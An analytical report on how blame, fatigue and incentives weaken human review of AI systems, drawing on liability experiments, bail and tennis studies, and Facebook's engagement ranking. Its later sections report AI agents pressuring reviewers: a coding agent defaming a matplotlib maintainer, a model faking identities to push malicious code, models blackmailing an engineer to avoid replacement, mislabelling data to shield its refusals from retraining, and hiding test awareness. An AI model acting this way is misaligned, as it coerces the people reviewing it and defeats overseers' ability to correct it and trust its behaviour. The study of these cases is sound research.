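Training might favour output that is easy to approve. Suppose a system is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and its reviewers approve everything that is correct and catch 60 per cent of the errors. They approve 94 per cent of its output. A new version makes the same number of errors but writes summaries that are easier to skim, and reviewers now catch only 20 per cent of the errors. The approval rate rises to 98 per cent. If reviewers still caught 60 per cent of errors, the system would have to cut its error rate from 10 to 3.3 per cent to reach the same approval rate. Training that counts only approvals rewards both changes equally,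 and rewriting the summaries may be much easier than eliminating two-thirds of the errors.

Reviewer fatigue also weakens an AI system's reward for being right. With attentive reviewers, halving the error rate from 10 to 5 per cent raises the approval rate by three percentage points, from 94 to 97 per cent. With tired reviewers who catch only 20 per cent of errors, the same improvement raises the approval rate by one point, from 98 to 99 per cent.

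Researchers have measured some links in this loop, while others rest on argument.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI output increases each reviewer's load | Measured at one company, where the load doubled (He and colleagues) |
| Reviewers with more to approve check less | Partly measured: people blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a session (Hyrax), and fewer pull requests received human comments as volume grew (He and colleagues) |
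| Developers train systems on approvals | Documented at Cursor, which trains on whether users accept its suggestions |
| Training on hurried approvals favours output that is easy to approve | Argued; the nearest experiment found that training on human ratings made wrong answers more convincing |
| That output makes later reviewers less careful | Argued |

The evidence for the first three links comes from different companies and products, and none of these studies follows one system through the whole loop. The company that He and colleagues studied mostly used coding tools from outside suppliers, so its reviewers' hurried approvals could train those tools only if the suppliers learned from those approvals.

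Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue. This could reveal an agent that adapts to tired users, but it would not show that training caused it to. A developer could test that by training two copies of the same model, the first on approvals from rested reviewers with short queues and the second on approvals from reviewers at the end of long shifts. New reviewers, all equally rested, would then check output from both copies, with the same errors planted in each. If they missed more errors in the second copy's output, the experiment would support the fourth and fifth links.

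## Who is blamed when a reviewer overrules the AI

A rested reviewer with a short queue and no agreement target can still have a reason to approve output she doubts. If the case goes badly, a manager, a patient's lawyer or a court may ask why she decided as she did, and the AI's recommendation will be on file. She can cite that recommendation in her defense if she followed it, but if she overruled it, the record can make it look as if she ignored a warning.

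| | Her decision turns out right | Her decision turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She follows the AI | Little credit, because the case looks routine | Less blame, because the system made the same mistake |
| She overrules the AI | Little credit, because the harm she prevented never happens | More blame, because the system was right |

The right-hand column can change her decisions even if she and the AI are as accurate as before. Suppose a mistake would bring her 60 units of blame with no recommendation on file, 50 if she followed the AI's recommendation, and 75 if she overruled it. If she thinks there is a 55 per cent chance that the recommendation is wrong, following it exposes her to 27.5 units on average (0.55 × 50) and overruling it to 33.75 (0.45 × 75). She therefore follows a recommendation that she thinks is probably wrong. She will overrule the AI only when she puts the chance of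 an error above 60 per cent; if blame were equal, the threshold would be 50 per cent.

### Mock jurors and a missed brain bleed

Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and colleagues tested this asymmetry in a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two hypothetical lawsuits. One involved a radiologist who missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and the other involved a radiologist who missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who died after delayed treatment.

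The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One version left AI out. The others varied whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether participants learned about the AI's error rates. These are some of the results for the brain bleed:

| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
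| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned its error rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. The share fell by about six percentage points when the AI also missed the bleed, which could be chance, since each group had at most about 270 people. It rose by almost 20 points when the AI found the bleed, which is unlikely to be chance. This is therefore stronger evidence that overruling the AI increases blame than that following it reduces blame.

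The error rate in the third row is the false omission rate, the share of the AI's all-clear results that are wrong. Bernstein suspects that people otherwise assume AI gets everything right, and says that learning about its errors makes them more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it. Citing the rate may help a defence lawyer, but a radiologist deciding whether to overrule the AI can't know whether a future jury will hear it.

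*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a follow-up experiment that found another way to reduce the penalty. Its 282 participants read about the brain bleed that the AI had flagged and the radiologist had missed. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (74.7 per cent) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9 per cent) when the radiologist had looked once before seeing the result and once after. The lower figure is close to the 56 per cent for a radiologist without AI in the earlier study, so a first reading made without the AI may remove most of the penalty. Reading the scan twice takes longer, as Bernstein acknowledged in an interview with AJMC (2026).

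Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that the risk of overruling the AI and being wrong discourages radiologists from disagreeing with it, and that patients then go through unnecessary scans and tests.

How much the AI adds to this caution depends on how much blame a false alarm brings. Suppose an unnecessary scan brings 5 units of blame. Without AI, a radiologist who thinks only about blame will order a further scan if she thinks the chance of a bleed is above 7.7 per cent (5/65). Her threshold falls to 6.3 per cent (5/80) if the AI has flagged a bleed, and rises to 9.1 per cent (5/55) if the AI has found none. These shifts are small because the fear of missing a bleed already makes her cautious. The asymmetry would affect decisions more in a job like Marta's, if wrongly paying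 a claim and wrongly refusing one brought similar blame.

### The same dose with and without the AI's support

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked American adults to judge a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as high. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient always came to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new American participants. They also recruited German adults and doctors, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

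Both studies mainly compare doctors who accepted the advice with doctors who rejected it. But a doctor who rejects advice to give the standard dose gives the high one, so that comparison mixes the effect of the advice with the effect of the dose. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the doctor gave.

| | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | High dose, AI agreed | High dose, AI disagreed |
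|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In 2020, the AI's agreement raised the American doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose she gave. In 2023, it raised her rating by 0.42 points, about a third as much. Americans may have become more used to AI making mistakes, though the two studies also recruited people through different survey companies. In Germany, the AI's agreement made a clear difference to ratings given by doctors only for the high dose, and to ratings given by other adults only for the standard dose.

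All these experiments leave out much of a real trial. Jurors normally hear expert witnesses for both sides and discuss the case with each other, and most malpractice claims settle before a jury sees them.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

A recommendation also contains information, so a reviewer may follow one because they learned something from it. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separates the two effects using a change in Kentucky's bail rules.

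In early 2011, Kentucky was already using a simple points checklist to predict whether arrested people would miss court or be arrested again before trial. Officials could tell the judge by phone whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June, a new law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the scoring. A judge could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

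The judges could already learn the risk level, so the recommendation should have had no effect if recommendations only inform. If a recommendation also reduces the blame for releasing someone who then commits a crime, judges should have released more low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, but not more high-risk ones. Albright found this pattern in about 131,000 cases. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk ones, from a starting rate of 31 per cent.

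Some of that rise could still come from new information, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimates that judges had used it in about 80 per cent of cases before the law. After allowing for the cases in which they had not, the recommendation alone raised release without money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off, an increase of 30 to 40 per cent. Albright also looked at people arrested for minor offences who had no risk points. A "low risk" label gave judges no new information about them, yet their rate of release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 66 per cent.

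This is good evidence that the recommendation influenced judges through more than the information it gave them. The evidence that it did so by reducing blame is weaker, because Albright could not observe blame. The law also told judges what the legislature wanted, and having to give a reason made departing from the recommendation slightly more trouble, so either could have contributed to the effect. The 2025 version of the paper emphasizes reduced liability, while Albright's current abstract refers more broadly to "changing the cost of certain decisions".

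In Kentucky, the recommendation may have offset an existing bias toward detention. Judges risk public anger when someone they release commits a crime, but nobody can find out whether a person they kept in jail would have behaved well. A recommendation to release gives judges some protection from blame if the person commits a crime. Judges still required money bail in about half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

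### Umpires whom a machine corrects in public

The bail judges heard the recommendation before they decided, whereas in professional tennis the machine's result comes after the officials' call. Since 2006, players at many tournaments have been able to challenge a line call, and a camera system called Hawk-Eye then shows on a stadium screen where the ball landed. If the officials were wrong, everyone watching sees their call overturned.

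In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) compared officials' initial calls in 109 men's matches played before Hawk-Eye challenges began and 589 played afterward. Hawk-Eye had tracked the ball in both periods, so the researchers could identify mistakes that nobody challenged.

| Where the ball landed | Type of mistake | Change in the error rate |
|---|---|---|
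| Up to 20 mm outside the line | Calling it "in" | Up 8.6 percentage points |
| Up to 20 mm inside the line | Calling it "out" | Down 4.1 percentage points |
| Within 100 mm of the line, either side | Both | Down 1.1 percentage points, which could be chance |

The officials did not become careless once a machine could correct them, but they made different mistakes. Almog and colleagues think the mistakes changed because one kind of reversal is more awkward. If officials wrongly let a rally continue, the reversal normally settles who won the point. If they wrongly call a ball out, play stops, and the chair umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, which players may dispute. Players' challenges led to the correction of 34 per cent of wrong "in" calls and 22 per cent of wrong "out" calls, so officials were not simply avoiding the mistake more likely to be corrected.

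The officials' behaviour within matches fits this explanation. After a reversal, they became less likely to repeat the same type of mistake on close balls, and they adjusted more after a wrong "out" call than after a wrong "in" call.

The before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized trial. When Almog and colleagues looked only at tournaments they observed in both periods, the shift was about 30 per cent smaller and no longer statistically significant. They also can't tell how much of the shift came from embarrassment and how much from wanting to avoid an argument.

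A deployer that exposes its reviewers' mistakes should therefore count each type of mistake separately. If Marta's insurer used software to find claims she had wrongly paid, but never looked for claims she had wrongly refused, she could improve her record by refusing more claims, including valid ones.

### The moral crumple zone

People who follow an automated system can still be blamed when it fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

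One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, and the reading operators relied on suggested there was plenty. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but managers had also ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters and cut corners on valve tests. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse but objects to blaming only them.

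In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the automated system and take over in an emergency, faced possible criminal charges.

Elish chose these cases to illustrate a pattern, so they don't show how common it is. The idea best fits AI reviewers who have little control over the result. In the *NEJM AI* study, half the participants sided against the radiologist even when the AI had missed the same bleed, but a radiologist who examines a scan herself has real control over the result. A reviewer with 15 seconds per item has much less control, but her name is still on the approval. If her employer can blame her for an error, it has less reason to give her more time or fix the system.

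### Checking harder or overruling too much

Fear of blame does not always lead people to defer to a machine. Its effect depends partly on which mistake brings more blame. The table starts with the amounts from the earlier example and then changes them.

| Blame for wrongly following | Blame for wrongly overruling | She overrules when the chance of an AI error is above | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
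| 50 | 75 | 60% | She defers too much |
| 100 | 150 | 60% | She still defers too much, but has twice as much reason to check |
| 75 | 50 | 40% | She overrules some recommendations that are probably right |

The last row could describe a reviewer in a moral crumple zone, if people expect her to catch all of the machine's failures but forgive her for being overcautious.

It also matters whether a reviewer can make better decisions by trying harder. After challenges began in tennis, officials' error rate within 100 mm of the line fell by 2.3 percentage points on non-serve shots, which averaged 83 km/h, although the evidence for this is borderline. The error rate on serves, which averaged 150 km/h, did not change overall, but it rose by 7.3 points on serves within 20 mm of the line. Almog and colleagues suggest that slower shots give officials more chance to improve by paying attention. A claims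 reviewer with time to reach page nine has a similar chance to improve, but one with only seconds per file can do little except change how readily she overrules the AI.

Overruling the AI more often can make decisions worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Concern about reputation can also lead people to reject good advice. Almog and colleagues cite an experiment in which workers used AI less, and performed worse, when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it.

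An AI's recommendation affects blame only if the people who might blame the reviewer know about it and take it seriously. In a study summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a researcher interviewed 23 criminal judges and other court officials in one US state about a tool that predicts reoffending. Judges routinely ignored the tool, and some of those interviewed did not know that their courts were supposed to use it. Those judges had little reason to fear that anyone would blame them for overruling it.

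Deployers can influence who is blamed through the records they keep. If a hospital stores only the AI's flag and the radiologist's final report, an override that goes wrong will look careless. If it also stores her first reading, her reasons and the AI's error rate on similar scans, an investigator can judge how carefully she decided. Job protection for people who override in good faith would reduce the risk to her more directly.

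## AI agents that threaten or reward the people reviewing them

An AI agent can now blame a reviewer for rejecting an AI system's output, as managers, lawyers and courts can. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change, and the agent published a 1,100-word attack on his character. Shambaugh described the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* and three later posts.

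### The rejected change to matplotlib

People download matplotlib about 130 million times a month. Its maintainers were already struggling to review a surge of low-quality code from AI tools, so they required a human who understood the change to take responsibility for any new code. The agent had also picked a task meant for beginners, a small speed improvement that Shambaugh had found and left for a new contributor to learn on. Describing it took him longer than making the change would have. He closed the agent's request as a matter of routine.

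The agent replied with a link to its post and the words "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib", as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). The agent had gone through Shambaugh's past contributions and searched the internet for personal information about him. It accused him of hypocrisy and said he had rejected the code because he felt threatened. Some details in the post were false. A second post listed lessons such as "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". The agent later apologized, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

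This is planned influence if the agent acted so that rejecting its code would have bad consequences for the reviewer. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision. The model may instead have imitated the angry posts that developers sometimes write about each other, without working out how its post would affect him. The remark about weaponizing research fits the first explanation better, although the agent wrote it after the attack.

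The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that gives an AI model broad permissions and tools. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually told it to reply without asking first. After people complained about the attack, the operator told it only to "act more professional" and left it running for six days after the post appeared. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes a conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

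OpenClaw agents take their personality from a text file called SOUL.md. This agent's file, which Shambaugh reproduced, described it as a "scientific programming God" that should have strong opinions, refuse to stand down and champion free speech. The file did not mention attacking anyone and contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared.

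### Whether the agent acted alone

Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval. He gives a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was pretending to be an AI.

Speed is the best evidence that a person didn't write the posts by hand. The agent researched and published two posts of about 1,000 words each faster than Shambaugh thinks a person could. The posts also read like AI writing, while the operator's own statement rambled and contained spelling mistakes. Shambaugh found that the account was active day and night for 59 hours, and that the attack appeared eight hours in.

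The operator could still have typed a one-line order and let the agent do the rest. They were able to message the agent throughout the 59 hours, and nobody has published a record of any messages. The operator is anonymous, may have invented the personality file, and had a reason to play down their part. Some evidence supports the operator's account. The agent said in a comment on GitHub, where the project keeps its code, that it had received guidance about arguing with maintainers only after the incident. It also apologized and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the operator were trying to cause trouble. Shambaugh's 75 per cent seems reasonable, but it is a personal estimate from the target of the attack, and it relies on statements that the operator or the agent could have made up.

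Shambaugh kept the request closed despite the pressure, and the maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth making, whoever wrote it. Shambaugh called the attack "ineffectual" in his first post.

The agent's post was more successful with other people than with Shambaugh. About a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its post. This informal count suggests that a reviewer can lose some reputation even when the attack fails. Ars Technica, a news site, then published an article containing quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him, and later withdrew it. He also spent hours that day writing a reply. A maintainer who expects all this to follow a rejection has more pressure to resist when she rejects code, even if she is sure that the code is bad.

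Shambaugh was unusually well prepared. He recognized that the author was an AI agent, so he did not fear that it was a violent stranger, and he had already removed his personal details from commercial databases.

### Fake accounts in a government test

In a second case, from a cybersecurity test in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In one run, the model created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026) reports that the model answered the maintainer's warning with "I don't think your warning is fair". The maintainer did not accept the code.

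When several fake accounts that appear independent vouch for a piece of code, they can make a reviewer think it is less likely to be wrong. They can also make her expect an argument with what seem to be several people if she rejects it, which makes rejecting it harder even if she can tell the code is wrong.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of AISI's 43 runs. Most of these actions did not put pressure on a reviewer. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and turned off some safeguards, and it accepted that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour. It found no evidence of resulting harm. The evidence is still stronger than in the matplotlib case in one respect, because the testers had the model's transcripts and did not have to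 rely on an anonymous operator's word.

### Blackmail in simulated companies

Anthropic had studied threats by AI agents before either case. "Agentic Misalignment," its June 2025 study, placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. In the best-known scenario, the model could read company email, which showed that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. The engineer counts as a reviewer here because he could stop the system. The model could let the replacement go ahead or threaten to reveal the affair.

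*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

These percentages do not predict how often an office agent would blackmail anyone. Anthropic's researchers deliberately limited the models to a choice between failure and harm, and they said real workplaces usually offer other options, such as raising an objection. Blackmail rates also depend heavily on how the instructions are worded. *From 8B to Frontier* describes a replication in which more permissive instructions raised the rate for one small model, Ministral 8B, from 18 to 68 per cent.

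The matplotlib case weakens the objection about forced choices, because the agent attacked the reviewer when it could have asked a person to vouch for the code or moved on to another project. But its personality file encouraged it to push back, so the case also supports the point about instructions.

A harder objection is that models may recognize the scenario as a test, which could distort the results in either direction. A model might misbehave because that seems to fit the story, or behave well because it expects someone to be watching.

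### Newer models and the problem of testing them

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the original test. The company first trained a model on examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios, but this reduced harmful behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to 3 per cent. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well. Because these examples differed from the test, the improvement is more likely to carry over to new situations.

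The perfect scores need some qualification. In the system card released with Haiku 4.5, which Willison quotes, Anthropic declined to publish full results for the blackmail tests because the model had often written that it recognized them, and the company did not trust the model's behaviour in them to be representative.

When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals that it was being tested, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent, according to Lynch and colleagues. Some of its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on detecting a test. But the rate was still far below the 96 per cent for Opus 4, so most of the improvement may be real, unless the researchers suppressed only some of these signals.

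A model's output is a poor guide to whether it suspects a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI testing in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions.

Anthropic now also looks inside its models for suspicion that they are being tested. In 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. The figure for three earlier models was between 32 and 36 per cent. On LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company does not report how this changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell how far to discount a good score.

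In its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents in cybersecurity tests. It kept that rating for Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The rating covers much more than pressure on reviewers, and serious harm to a maintainer could fall far short of a catastrophe.

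### When a threat changes the decision

The blackmail experiments measure what models attempt, but they provide no evidence about how people respond, because the engineer was fictional. The maintainer refused in both real cases, but this is weak evidence about reviewers in general. A reviewer who gave in to blackmail would have a strong reason to keep quiet, so successful threats are less likely than failed ones to become public.

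A reviewer's choice depends on how much she values the right outcome, how large the threatened penalty is, and how much overriding the agent raises the chance of that penalty. Suppose Marta would give up €100 to stop a wrongful refusal prepared by an AI agent. The agent warns her that if she overrides it, it will send her manager a complaint, which would cost her €400 in lost pay. She thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it will do this if she overrides the refusal and no chance if she approves it. Overriding would therefore cost her €200 on average, which is more than the €100 she would give up, so she approves the refusal.

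The threat fails if the manager ignores three out of four complaints from the agent, because the expected cost then falls to €50. It also fails if approving does little to prevent a complaint. If Marta thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the agent will complain even if she approves, overriding adds only 10 percentage points to the risk, or €40, so she overrides.

Similarly, Shambaugh would probably have gained nothing by accepting the code, because the agent published its attack before he had any chance to give in, and the post stayed up even after the apology. An attack like this may have more effect on the next maintainer, who now knows that such an agent might carry out a threat.

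Threats may also be more believable from an agent than from a person. A human blackmailer risks prison and gains little by carrying out the threat once the victim has refused. An agent can write a complaint in seconds and faces no comparable punishment.

Sharing the decision can protect Marta, but only if the agent cannot see how she voted. Each panel in the table has three reviewers and decides by majority. The other two reviewers are each equally likely to approve or reject, so Marta's vote decides the result half the time, and a vote to reject is worth €50 to her instead of €100.

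| Arrangement | Value to Marta of rejecting | Expected loss from rejecting | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| She decides alone, and the agent knows who she is | €100 | €200 | Approve |
| Panel with open votes; the agent complains about everyone who votes to reject | €50 | €200 | Approve |
| Panel with secret votes; if it rejects, the agent complains about one member at random | €50 | €33 | Reject |
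| She decides alone, and the agent cannot find out who she is | €100 | €0 | Reject |

The panel with open votes is worse than no panel. Marta still faces the whole complaint if she votes to reject, but her vote often makes no difference, so she has more reason to leave rejecting to the others. With secret votes, her vote adds to the risk only when it causes the panel to reject, and the complaint then has a one-in-three chance of naming her. If the agent could complain about all three members at full cost to each, her expected loss would rise to €100 and she would approve again.

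matplotlib's maintainers shared their policy on AI code, but the agent could see who had closed its request, and it went after him personally. Had a common project account closed it, the agent would have found it harder to single anyone out. Such an arrangement would not stop an agent that can work out who is on duty, and it makes a careless reviewer harder to identify too. An open project would also have to check that the people taking part in a decision are real, since Mythos 5 showed that an agent can invent extra ones.

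An AI reviewer, unlike a human one, has no pay or reputation for an agent to threaten, but it may have a stake of its own. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for which the correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 per cent of cases when told that the "non-compliant" label would be used to train such refusals away, and in 16.7 per cent when told that the opposite label would be used for this purpose. The effect may be smaller on other issues, because the researchers chose transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to treat as morally important.

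### Rewards for approving

An agent could also offer Marta €150 to approve, more than the €100 that stopping the error is worth to her. An AI agent with a spending account would be using its deployer's money, whereas the agent in Tirole's model pays for silence himself.

A successful reward costs the agent more than a successful threat, because the agent has to pay the reward but never has to carry out the threat. Buying Marta's approval on 100 claims would cost €15,000, while threatening her would cost nothing if the threat always worked.

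An agent can bribe a three-person panel almost for free if the votes are open, even though having to win over two members seems to make bribery even more expensive. Suppose it promises each member who votes to approve €150 if her vote decides the result and €1 if it does not. If the other two disagree with each other, Marta gains more from the €150 than from stopping the error. If they agree, she cannot change the result and might as well take the €1. Approving pays better either way, so all three approve, no single vote is decisive, and the agent pays €3 in total. The scheme fails if the votes are secret, or if the members value an honest vote at more than €1 even when it changes nothing, as many people surely do.

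Rewards need not involve money. In one simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 played Atlas, an assistant to a research team at a fictional version of Anthropic. Atlas believed that the company was about to publish a misleading safety result. It raised this internally, and the leadership told it to drop the issue. After the launch, Atlas tried to email outside auditors, but the company's systems blocked the attempt. Atlas then turned to Jenny, a junior researcher it had helped earlier.

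Jenny, who was played by another AI model, was afraid of losing her job. Atlas, an AI agent, told her that it would not ask her to sacrifice her career, but it also sent her evidence, thanked her for believing it and promised her every document she might need if she acted. "You wouldn't be alone," it wrote. Atlas eventually drafted a question for her to post in a channel that researchers at other companies could read, and she posted it. The case shows what an agent may offer, but not whether a person would accept. Jenny was not responsible for approving Atlas's work, but an agent could offer the same help and gratitude to someone who was.

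The researchers could not say how often this happens, because each of Atlas's messages looked reasonable by itself and there was no reliable way to score the whole sequence automatically. An employer would also find the behavior hard to detect for the same reasons.

The conflict is sharper when an agent controls something its reviewers want. Lynch and colleagues mention Project Vend, in which an AI agent runs a shop inside an office. A customer who also had to approve the agent's decisions might hesitate to reject one if the agent could give her a discount. The conflict would be stronger if an agent hired, paid or rated people who also reviewed its work. A deployer could look for such conflicts by checking whether anyone who approves the agent's output also receives money, discounts or ratings from it.

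## Recommender and chatbot teams judged by the engagement their systems produce

At social media and chatbot companies, the people who can restrain an AI system often depend on it to meet their own targets. A recommender system chooses which posts or videos each user sees, and its developers tune it to raise engagement, meaning how often people visit, how long they stay, and how much they click, comment and share. Engagement is also a common goal for the team itself, and it may affect performance reviews and bonuses. The same team, or its managers, decides whether to give up some engagement to make the system less harmful. They review the system as a whole rather than individual outputs, so one decision can change billions of outputs.

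In this invented example, a team earns a bonus if comments rise by 5 per cent in a year. Its new ranking system raises them by 6 per cent, but a colleague finds that 2 percentage points of the rise come from posts that start quarrels. Removing those posts would cut the rise to 4 per cent and lose the team its bonus. If they had added only half a point, the team could have removed them and kept the bonus. A system that is better at starting quarrels therefore gives the team a stronger financial reason not to stop it.

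This influence is unintended if the team happens to have a bonus tied to engagement. It comes closer to selected influence if the team tests several versions and keeps the one that raises comments most, because restraining that version may also reduce the team's bonus the most.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed, each user's personalized stream of posts, would favour "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) between friends and family. He said that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting, and that he expected the change to reduce the time they spent on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported a second motive, based on internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and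 staff feared that users would eventually leave.

MSI became a goal for staff as well as a way to rank posts. Zuckerberg changed product managers' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact. In an internal note from December 2017, quoted in a CNN report carried by KEYT, an employee wrote that News Feed had "decided to goal on meaningful interactions" in November and had little more than a month to choose the weights. The main ones were:

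| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

The points measured how much people responded, whether or not they liked what they saw. An angry reaction was worth as much as a loving one, and five times as much as a like. According to Inverse, one employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait.

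A BuzzFeed post about things white people say drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant, together they would be worth as many points as 480,000 likes, before adjustments. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed Facebook to complain that divisive posts spread widely while BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care did not. BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the ranking change, which gave Peretti a business reason to complain, but Facebook's data scientists cited his email in a memo warning of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

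Facebook's researchers also found that reshared posts contained a disproportionate amount of misinformation and violent content. In April 2019 two of them reported that a Polish party's social media team had moved from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80 per cent negative, and that the team attributed the change to the new algorithm. Spanish parties told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. Many users surveyed in the summer of 2018 thought their feeds had got worse.

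However, the change worked by the company's main measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Time spent on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted.

### The fixes Facebook refused or delayed

Facebook's integrity team was responsible for improving the quality of content. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting the spread of posts to people who neither knew nor followed the original poster. The team later focused on "downstream MSI", which promoted a post if the system predicted that people would comment on or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

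Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to reduce the boost more widely. She wrote in an April 2020 memo that he was open to testing the idea, but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

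The memo is strong evidence because Stepanov wrote it for colleagues soon after the meeting and gave the engagement measure as the reason for holding back. It also shows that the people who found the problem, like naviHealth's coordinators, could not fix it alone. It does not show that anyone was protecting a bonus. Zuckerberg had reasons to care about engagement apart from staff pay, since Facebook makes nearly all its money by selling users' attention to advertisers.

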